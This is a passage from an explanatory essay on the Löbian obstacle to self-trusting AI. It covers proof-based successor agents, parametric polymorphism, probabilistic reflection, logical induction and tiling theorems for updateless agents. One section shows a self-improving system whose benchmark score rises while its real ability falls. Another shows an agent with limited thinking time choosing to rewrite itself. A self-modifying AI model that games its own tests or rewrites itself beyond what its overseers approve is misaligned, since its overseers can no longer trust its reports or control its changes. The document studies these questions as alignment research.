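The fourth demand is impossible as well, as the mathematician Nik Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, showed. Let φ(n) be "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in this theory". The theory can reason that if n encodes no such proof, a calculation confirms it, and so φ(n) is provable. If n does encode one, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, φ(n) included. Either way φ(n) is provable, for every n. If the theory could now conclude that φ(n) is true for every n, it would have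 proved its own consistency, contradicting Gödel's second theorem. (The first of the two constructions does allow a weaker form of the fourth demand, in which the agent generalises from what its successor's theory can prove.)

### An endless descending sequence

The first construction avoids the finite chain by using theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each of which contains T and the soundness schema for the next. These theories are all inconsistent by Löb's theorem, even though none of them contains its own soundness schema.

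Let I be the sentence "every theory in the list is inconsistent", and suppose T proves I. Each Tₙ contains T, so it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent, and hence that Tₙ₊₁ proves 0 = 1. Since Tₙ also has the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁, it proves 0 = 1 too. Every theory in the list is then inconsistent, so I is true. We can carry out this reasoning in T, so T proves □I → I. By Löb's theorem, T proves I. The supposition was therefore correct, and every theory in the list is inconsistent.

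Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repair the sequence by letting Tₙ rely on Tₙ₊₁ only if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory, which are much stronger than PA. This condition can be checked by calculation for any particular n. If ZF is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, the condition always holds and the chain of successors never ends. But a theory like PA cannot prove that the condition always holds, so the argument above no longer produces a contradiction.

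Unfortunately, T₀ can prove that it would be inconsistent if the condition always held. It therefore proves that the condition fails for some number or, in other words, that ZF is inconsistent. Yet for each particular number, it also proves that the condition holds. Gödel needed an extra assumption to exclude this same bizarre behaviour. An agent using T₀ would be certain that a program searching ZF for a contradiction will eventually stop, and it might stake the greenhouse on that.

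### Safe for κ steps

The second construction, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff credit to Benja Fallenstein, a researcher who worked with MIRI, uses one theory for every agent. The report calls it parametric polymorphism. The theory adds to T a symbol κ, which stands for some whole number that the axioms do not specify. There is one new axiom for each formula φ:

If κ > 0 and this theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

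So the theory can rely on its own proofs, but each time it does so it has to reduce κ by one.

The theory is consistent if the axioms of T are true of the whole numbers. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true, because their condition κ > 0 fails. Suppose that all the axioms hold when κ is some number n. Then everything the theory proves holds when κ is n, so φ(n) is true whenever the theory proves φ(κ). This is what the new axioms require when κ is n + 1. By induction, the axioms hold whatever whole number κ is.

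The agents' rule changes to match, so an agent now acts only after proving that the greenhouse will then stay above freezing for κ steps. Suppose A1 is considering building A0 and has checked that the greenhouse will stay safe during the one step that building takes. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, A0 will act only on a proof that the greenhouse is safe for κ steps, from which A1 may infer that it is safe for κ − 1. The building step brings the total to κ, so A1 has met its own rule. A0 can approve the next agent in the same way with the same theory.

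This theory proves no falsehoods about numbers. The designers can see that the axioms hold for κ = 10, κ = 1,000,000 and every other number, so they can conclude that the greenhouse never freezes. But the agent can't conclude this, or even prove that κ is greater than 0, so for all it can prove, "safe for κ steps" may mean safe for zero steps. It is unclear what such an agent would believe about its future.

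### Weaver's alternative

Weaver proposes changing what entitles an agent to act. He adds a predicate W to the theory, where W(φ) means that φ is assertible, or has a perfect rational justification. The theory includes φ → W(φ) but not W(φ) → φ. For statements involving W, it uses intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that "ψ or not ψ" always holds.

A liar sentence for this predicate does no harm. Let L be "L is not assertible". If L holds, then L is not assertible, but φ → W(φ) makes it assertible. This is a contradiction, so the theory proves "not L". The theory would contradict itself if it also proved that L is not assertible, since that is L itself, but that proof would require W(φ) → φ.

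Weaver shows that such a theory proves that all its own theorems, and its own consistency, are assertible. He then adds the rule that if φ would entitle the agent to act, so does W(φ). When the assistant reports a proof of φ, the agent infers W(φ) and may act without checking the proof. The same rule covers the case where the agent knows that it can prove φ(n) for every n.

The agent still never concludes that φ is true. Its designers have to establish that from outside, using Weaver's proof that if the axioms of the original theory are true, the new theory never proves a false statement of arithmetic or proves that a false statement is assertible. The proposal resembles parametric polymorphism in this respect.

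Weaver agrees that delegation is harder, because the parent must approve in advance every judgement its offspring might make. He suggests either letting the offspring only prove theorems and never act, or nesting the assertibility predicate. With nesting, the first agent must show that the goal is achieved, prefixed by κ₁ copies of "it is assertible that". The next agent needs κ₂ copies, one fewer, and so on forever. The κ's cannot all be ordinary whole numbers, since those can't decrease forever, and Weaver assumes without proof that his theorems carry over to this setting. He doubts that the problem, as stated, has any solution without such oddities.

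### Does the obstacle matter?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff deny that the obstacle will stop anyone from building AI. The work is defended in the discussion under Yudkowsky's post on the grounds that anyone who builds a safe self-improving system will have got past the problem by then, perhaps as a side effect of solving something else. The dispute is over whether studying it early is useful.

People make plans, change their minds and trust their future selves without proving anything in PA. Defenders of the research accept that Löb's theorem does not limit ordinary human reasoning, but they doubt that such reasoning is reliable enough. Someone who made a billion small edits to their own brain, after thinking carefully about each, would probably end up with different values or stop functioning. This is a good reason to want something more reliable than careful human reasoning, but it doesn't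 show that only formal proof can provide it.

Critics familiar with program verification raise the more practical objection that an AI can choose a successor that is easy to verify. It might, for example, divide the possible situations into finitely many groups and check every transition between them. The reply is that this works when the parent understands the successor's details, but the first agent in a long line has to approve successors that will build others with designs it could not follow. For that it needs the general claim that each agent will check the next one properly, which leads back to line 4. This reply is persuasive if the first agent must vouch for the whole line in advance, but much less so if people, or a separate checker with a stronger theory, examine each new version when it appears.

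Commenters under the post suggested a related arrangement, in which the system's beliefs can change but the part that makes decisions cannot. A fixed core like this can avoid the obstacle. Before approving a change inside the system, it only has to prove that it will still be there to check every later act, not that the goal will be achieved. But the core can then never improve, and the arrangement depends on a firm boundary between the system and the world. An agent with a robotic arm could build a second machine across the room. The obstacle returns in that case because approving the machine is an ordinary act in the world, which requires a proof that the goal will be achieved.

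The remaining objection is that real agents are not theorem provers. One commenter said that the report's model was one of a vast number of possible models, and no more likely to be relevant than one that treats a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy. Yudkowsky concedes that the model is far from any realistic AI and compares it to a description of perfect chess with unlimited computing power. That description is far from a working chess program, but someone who couldn't give it would not understand chess well enough to write the program. It is uncertain whether self-improvement is like chess in this way, and Yudkowsky admits this.

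The report acknowledges a serious gap between its model and agents that use probabilities. In logic, a proof remains valid whatever else one learns, so a reliable checker can accept proofs from an unreliable source, which can do no worse than withhold a good proof. When an agent reasons with probabilities, new evidence can turn a good bet into a bad one, so a source can do real damage by hiding that evidence. The report left self-modifying agents that use probabilities as an open problem. Tiling theorems from 2025 address this problem for agents that maximise expected utility.

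### Systems that test their changes

Existing self-improving systems mostly test changes instead of proving them safe. Several are named after the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. That machine would rewrite its own code only after finding a proof that the change increases expected utility. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) does not require such a proof. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) groups it with systems that rewrite the code directing a language model, and says it relies on external benchmarks and evaluation criteria that people designed.

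Such a system never needs line 4, so Löb's theorem does not block it. But it runs the risk that the proofs were meant to remove, because a benchmark can miss damage. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, give a simple example in which every accepted change makes the system worse. The system is tested on ten tasks with a time limit. The first version solves all ten correctly but too slowly, so it scores 0. Each new version solves one more task instantly but gets one more of the slow tasks wrong. After five updates, the test score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the system can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. This happens without any attempt to cheat. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

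### What the impossibility results of 2026 prove

Moser and colleagues also prove that no automatic gate can decide, for every current program and every proposed replacement, to accept the replacement if it is an improvement and reject it otherwise. The proof builds a replacement that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. This construction mirrors the liar sentence, with "accepted" in place of "true". The result also holds for gates that use randomness and err at most a third of the time.

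The proof depends on programs having no time limit. If a replacement counts as better only when it succeeds within a fixed number of steps, a gate can run a finite list of candidates to see which succeed. A candidate can no longer use the trick, because running the gate would take it past the limit. The guarantee then covers only the timed score, which the gate wrongly relied on in the ten-task example. A gate that requires proofs, like Schmidhuber's, never accepts a bad change if its proof system is sound, but it misses infinitely many good ones.

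Zhang and colleagues likewise argue that no procedure can decide in general whether a modification is an improvement. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves a similar result about safety in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. If programs modify themselves by a fixed rule, and that rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, then under some further technical conditions no algorithm can tell for every program whether its next modification will change its safety status.

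All these theorems show that no single method works for all programs, but they don't rule out verifying that a particular program is safe. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will halt, but a program that prints one word and stops clearly halts.

Gumbau Mezquita overlooks this difference when he concludes that continued safety can be certified only for a system that has stopped changing its behaviour. A small counterexample meets all the conditions of his theorem. Call a program safe if it always gives an answer. Suppose that each new version adds two wherever the old version gave an even number, and runs forever wherever the old version gave an odd number. A program that answers 0 to every question then becomes one that answers 2, then 4, then 6. It never stops changing, and a one-line induction proves that every version is safe.

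An agent can often escape the general results by choosing a successor simple enough to verify. The Löbian obstacle, which comes from Löb's theorem, is different because it concerns a kind of successor the agent has good reason to want, one that reasons as well as the agent does and acts on its own proofs.

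## Probability in place of proof: reflection, logical uncertainty and self-trust

A reasoner with degrees of belief can give the liar sentence a probability between 0 and 1 instead of accepting or rejecting it. Kripke's theory also puts the liar in a gap between true and false, but it gives no further information about the sentences in that gap, whereas a probability does. In 2013 Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, worked out this idea with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, which announced their result, calls it a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

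### Knowing one's own probabilities

Let P(φ) be the probability a reasoner assigns to the sentence φ. To have beliefs about its own beliefs, the reasoner needs a symbol for P in its language, so that its sentences can contain P(⌜φ⌝). P must also obey the ordinary rules of probability and give probability 1 to the axioms of a theory such as PA.

Exact self-knowledge would mean that for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

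a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

A coherent reasoner cannot be certain of every true statement about its own probabilities. The diagonal lemma yields a sentence G with G ↔ P(⌜G⌝) < 1, or "I am not certain of this sentence." If P(G) is below 1, the reasoner is certain that it is below 1. That is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1, a contradiction. If P(G) is 1, the reasoner is certain that it is 1, so it cannot be certain that it is below 1. It is therefore not certain of G, so P(G) is below 1, which is again a contradiction.

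Christiano and his colleagues kept only one direction:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

This is probabilistic reflection. It gives the reasoner knowledge of its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, but not of their exact values. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, a commentary on the 2013 paper, shows how this works for sentences such as G ↔ P(⌜G⌝) < 0.7:

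- If P(G) is above 0.7, the reasoner is certain that it is above 0.7. So it is certain that G is false, and P(G) = 0.
- If P(G) is below 0.7, the reasoner is certain that it is below 0.7. So it is certain of G, and P(G) = 1.
- If P(G) is exactly 0.7, no contradiction follows.

In the third case, the principle applies only to intervals that have 0.7 strictly inside them. The reasoner is certain that P(G) lies between 0.6999 and 0.7001, but does not know whether it is below 0.7. It gives probability 0.7 to "slightly below" and 0.3 to "0.7 or slightly above", as a probability of 0.7 for G requires.

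G, the sentence that ruled out exact self-knowledge, also gets a consistent probability. The first half of the earlier argument still works, so P(G) = 1. The reasoner is then certain that P(G) is below 1 but above 0.999, 0.9999 and so on. It is therefore certain of something false about itself, but the error is smaller than any margin one can name.

### Why such probabilities exist, and what they cost

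The proof that some P satisfies the principle applies a fixed-point theorem to the set of all probability functions that obey the rules above. For each function Q in the set, we list every true statement of the form "Q(φ) lies between a and b", writing the symbol P in place of Q. We then link Q to every function in the set that gives all the listed statements probability 1. At least one such function always exists, because the theory's axioms do not mention P and we can interpret the symbol as Q. The theorem gives a function linked to itself, which therefore satisfies probabilistic reflection.

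Kakutani's theorem guarantees that such a function exists, provided that the links are preserved in the limit. This condition depends on the strict inequalities. If Q(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so do the values that all functions close enough to Q assign to φ, and the functions linked to them give probability 1 to the statement that φ's probability lies strictly between a and b. Exact self-knowledge would also require the converse, which fails in the limit because a sequence of values inside an interval can converge to an endpoint.

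Yudkowsky pointed out in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) that the proof does not show how to compute P. No program can compute P, even to within a quarter, because such a program could sort all sentences into two groups, with every theorem of PA in one and every refutable sentence in the other, which logicians have proved impossible.

The reasoner also cannot be certain that it satisfies the principle. Suppose it were certain of the principle and of the ordinary rules of probability as they apply to P. It is already certain that P(G) < 1, where G is "I am not certain of this sentence". By the principle, it would be certain that the statement "P(G) < 1" has probability 1. That statement is equivalent to G, so the reasoner would also be certain that P(G) = 1, which contradicts its certainty that P(G) < 1.

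Other logicians have since found similar limits on what a theory can prove about its own probabilities. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2022) starts from the usual rules of probability and a rule that whatever the theory proves has probability 1. It then adds the axiom that if a sentence has probability 1, the claim that it does also has probability 1. This is Löb's third condition again, and it makes the theory inconsistent. Let λ be the sentence "λ does not have probability 1". If λ had probability 1, the new axiom would give probability 1 to "λ has probability 1", which is equivalent to "not λ". The rules of probability don't allow λ and "not λ" to both have probability 1, so λ does not have probability 1. The theory has now proved λ, so λ has probability 1, which is a contradiction.

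The argument shows only that the theory cannot have as an axiom that the reasoner is certain of all its certainties. It leaves open that a reasoner happens to be. Cieśliński and colleagues also prove that no consistent extension of their theory can prove, for every φ, that if the extension proves φ, then φ has probability 1, even though it follows this rule.

If a reasoner tries to avoid these troubles by being certain of every truth of arithmetic, provable or not, then no formula of arithmetic can define its probabilities, as Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*. If one could, "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. They therefore require certainty only about what is provable. Some probability functions that meet this requirement are definable in arithmetic, but none is computable.

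### A market in sentences

A program cannot compute such probabilities, but it can make guesses and improve them. To do this, it needs a way to handle logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. A person may know exactly how to calculate the 87,653rd digit of π and still not know whether it is a 7. To find out, the person needs more time to think rather than more observations of the world.

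Standard probability theory does not allow this uncertainty. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. The reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of the axioms.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces these rules with a weaker requirement, described in terms of a market. Each sentence φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for φ on day n, Pₙ(φ), is the price at which it will buy or sell the share that day. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences. Each trader is a strategy for exploiting mispriced shares, and it must be efficient to compute, meaning that the time for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also change continuously with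 prices, so they cannot jump when a price crosses a threshold.

A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. "Possible" here means compatible, by propositional logic, with what the theorem prover has found so far. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a procedure that meets it is a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues gave such an algorithm. In outline, it gives each trader a limited budget, combines them all into one trader, and searches every day for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing.

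Many properties follow from the criterion because a trader could profit from any lasting pattern of error. If the price of φ rose and fell forever by a noticeable amount, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so every price must converge. If an efficient program prints one theorem after another, the inductor eventually gives each a probability close to 1 by the day it appears, perhaps long before the theorem prover reaches it. If nobody can efficiently predict the distant digits of π, the probability the inductor assigns to a given one being a 7 approaches 10 per cent.

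A trader can also profit from errors about the liar. For each day n, let χₙ be the sentence "Pₙ(χₙ) < 0.8". If the price stayed well below 0.8, the sentences would be true, and a trader could keep buying shares that pay a dollar for less than 80 cents each. If the price stayed well above 0.8, the sentences would be false, and a trader could profit by selling. The price must therefore converge on 0.8, as it does under probabilistic reflection. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), the abridged version of the paper, compares this to a friend with a brain scanner who asks how likely you are to give this very claim a probability below 80 per cent at ten o'clock tomorrow. Your confidence would end so close to 80 per cent that you could not tell whether the scanner would find it below that figure.

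### Trusting later beliefs

If a theory is consistent, a logical inductor over that theory learns to expect that its theorem prover will not find a contradiction within any stated computable time. It never becomes certain that the theory contains no contradiction at all, because in the limit it assigns probability 1 only to what the theory proves, and by Gödel's second theorem the theory cannot prove its own consistency.

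A logical inductor also learns to trust its own later beliefs, but the natural definitions of trust are either too weak or too strong. One that is too weak requires only that today's probability equal the average of the probabilities the reasoner expects to have later. Logical inductors come to satisfy this, but so could a reasoner that expects its later beliefs to be wrong. Suppose it gives φ probability 0.5 and is certain that it will later reject φ if φ is true and accept it if φ is false. The average of its expected later probabilities is still 0.5, so it meets the definition.

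A stronger demand is that if the reasoner learns that its later probability for φ will be above p, it should now give φ a probability of at least p. A liar sentence rules this out. Let χ be "my later probability for χ will be below p". If the reasoner learns that its later probability for χ will be above p, it should conclude that χ is false, and so give χ a probability below p.

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore blur the information about the later belief. Let w be a weight that is 0 if the later probability is at most p and rises steadily to 1 when it exceeds p by a small margin δ. Let [φ] be 1 if φ is true and 0 if not, and let E stand for what the inductor expects now. Their theorem is that

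E(w × [φ]) ≥ p × E(w),

apart from an error that shrinks to zero as time goes on. In other words, among the futures in which the inductor will be clearly more than p confident in φ, it now expects φ to be true at least a fraction p of the time. The liar sentence causes no trouble because its later probability is so close to p that the weight is almost zero.

This is the closest any of these systems comes to the soundness schema, but it holds only in the long run. The theorems give no useful bound on how long it takes, so at any given time the inductor may be badly wrong about itself. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It wastes computing time and does not select which questions to spend it on.

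### From belief to action

Consistent beliefs about oneself don't guarantee sensible choices. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post gave an example. Let G be "P(G) < 0.1", which by the usual argument has probability 0.1. Option A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, and option B pays 5. A is worth 9 on average, so the agent should take it. But suppose the agent is certain that it will choose B. Probabilistic reflection puts almost no constraint on what it expects if it chooses A. So it may believe that G would probably be true in that case, value A at less than 5, and choose B, as it was certain it would.

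Probability removes the obstacle that stopped the proof-based agents. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Suppose □φ means "I give φ a probability of at least 0.9." A reasoner with probabilistic reflection is certain that it gives 0 = 1 a probability below 0.9. It is therefore certain of "if I give 0 = 1 a probability of at least 0.9, then 0 = 1", because the if-clause is false. If Löb's theorem applied, the reasoner would have to be certain that 0 = 1, and it is not. Löb's proof fails at the third condition. A reasoner that gives φ a probability of exactly 0.9 can be certain only that it gives φ at least some number just below 0.9, such as 0.8999, and the proof works only if the two numbers are the same.

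That removes an objection to trusting a successor but gives no reason to trust one. A well-calibrated reasoner should not accept "if I give φ a probability of 0.9, then φ" in general, because about a tenth of the sentences it gives that probability will be false. It has to judge a successor by how much good it expects the successor to do.

### A tiling theorem for agents that maximise expected utility

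Demski and colleagues proved such a result for agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT). An updateless agent responds to an observation in the way it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, judged by its original probabilities, rather than choosing the action that is best given what it has observed. UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, whereas UDT 1.1 chooses its responses to all possible observations at once.

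UDT 1.1 tiles almost trivially if only outward behaviour affects the outcome, because any plan that involves self-modification is then worth exactly as much as a plan with the same behaviour and no self-modification. But this agent settles everything in advance and never has to trust a later choice, so the result does not respect the Vingean principle. Theorem 3 of the paper concerns UDT 1.0, which leaves choices for later.

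Suppose the agent is considering an action m that would rewrite its own code so that it responds to some other observation with the action b₀. Let m̂ be an action that looks the same from outside but changes nothing, such as a robot only pretending to solder its circuits. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- Limited Self-Modification: m fixes the response to just one other observation, and cannot force a further self-modification.
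- Fine-Grained Fairness: m is worth exactly as much as m̂ would be if the agent were going to respond with b₀ anyway.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: consider the best pair of actions, one for now and one for the other observation. The agent expects at least as much from "the second action will be whichever one belongs to the best pair" as from that pair named outright.
- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the response that looks best by itself is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
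- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it chooses by the rule of UDT 1.0, though it need not know what it will choose.

Action Coordination is needed because UDT 1.0 can get stuck on the worse of two options. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button on two occasions, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it will probably press red on the other occasion, red looks better now, even though it would gain by rewriting itself to press green both times.

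In the table, a is any action the agent can take now without modifying itself, and b is any response to the other observation. E is the expected utility given the actions in brackets. Each line continues the one above.

| Expected utility | Reason |
|---|---|
| E(m) = E(m̂, b₀) | Limited Self-Modification, Fine-Grained Fairness |
| ≤ the largest E(a, b₀) | m̂ is one of the actions a |
| ≤ the largest E(a, b) | b₀ is one of the responses b |
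| ≤ the largest E(a, "the b in the best pair") | Faith in Joint Argmax |
| = the largest E(a, "the b that looks best by itself") | Action Coordination |
| = the largest E(a) | Knowledge of Decision Procedure |

So the agent never strictly prefers rewriting itself to taking the best ordinary action, though it may be indifferent between them.

Faith in Joint Argmax plays the same role as the soundness schema did for the proof-based parent. It lets the agent infer "my later choice will be good" from "my later choice will come from this procedure". Demski and colleagues themselves object to it because the agent must know, or overestimate, how good its choice will be, even though it need not know what it will choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

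An agent with limited time to think can easily fail the condition. Suppose it expects a value of 6 from one response and 5 from another, but has not yet worked out which it will favour when it compares them later. It might then expect only 5.5 from leaving the choice open, and prefer to rewrite itself to force the first response.

Demski and colleagues hope to replace the assumption with a realistic account of logical uncertainty, starting from logical induction. But logical induction fits badly with updatelessness, because an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues suggest fixes but have not proved a tiling theorem for an updateless agent that uses logical induction.

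A later manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken the assumption. It is unsigned and undated, but it cites work from September 2025. Its first result is easy to check. The proof uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once, so if the assumption fails by at most ε, the agent prefers self-modification by at most ε. The manuscript then argues that the average error tends to zero for an agent that faces the same choices repeatedly and learns from the rewards.

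This result requires either further assumptions about how the agent's choices are related or an agent that never stops trying every combination of ordinary actions, though it does so less and less often. An agent that chooses only once can't do the second. An average that tends to zero also allows occasional large errors, and one bad rewrite may do lasting harm. The setting also makes the problem easier. If one combination of actions is clearly best, the agent ends up choosing it almost every time, so it can largely predict the choices it is supposed to trust. This avoids the difficulty behind the Vingean principle.
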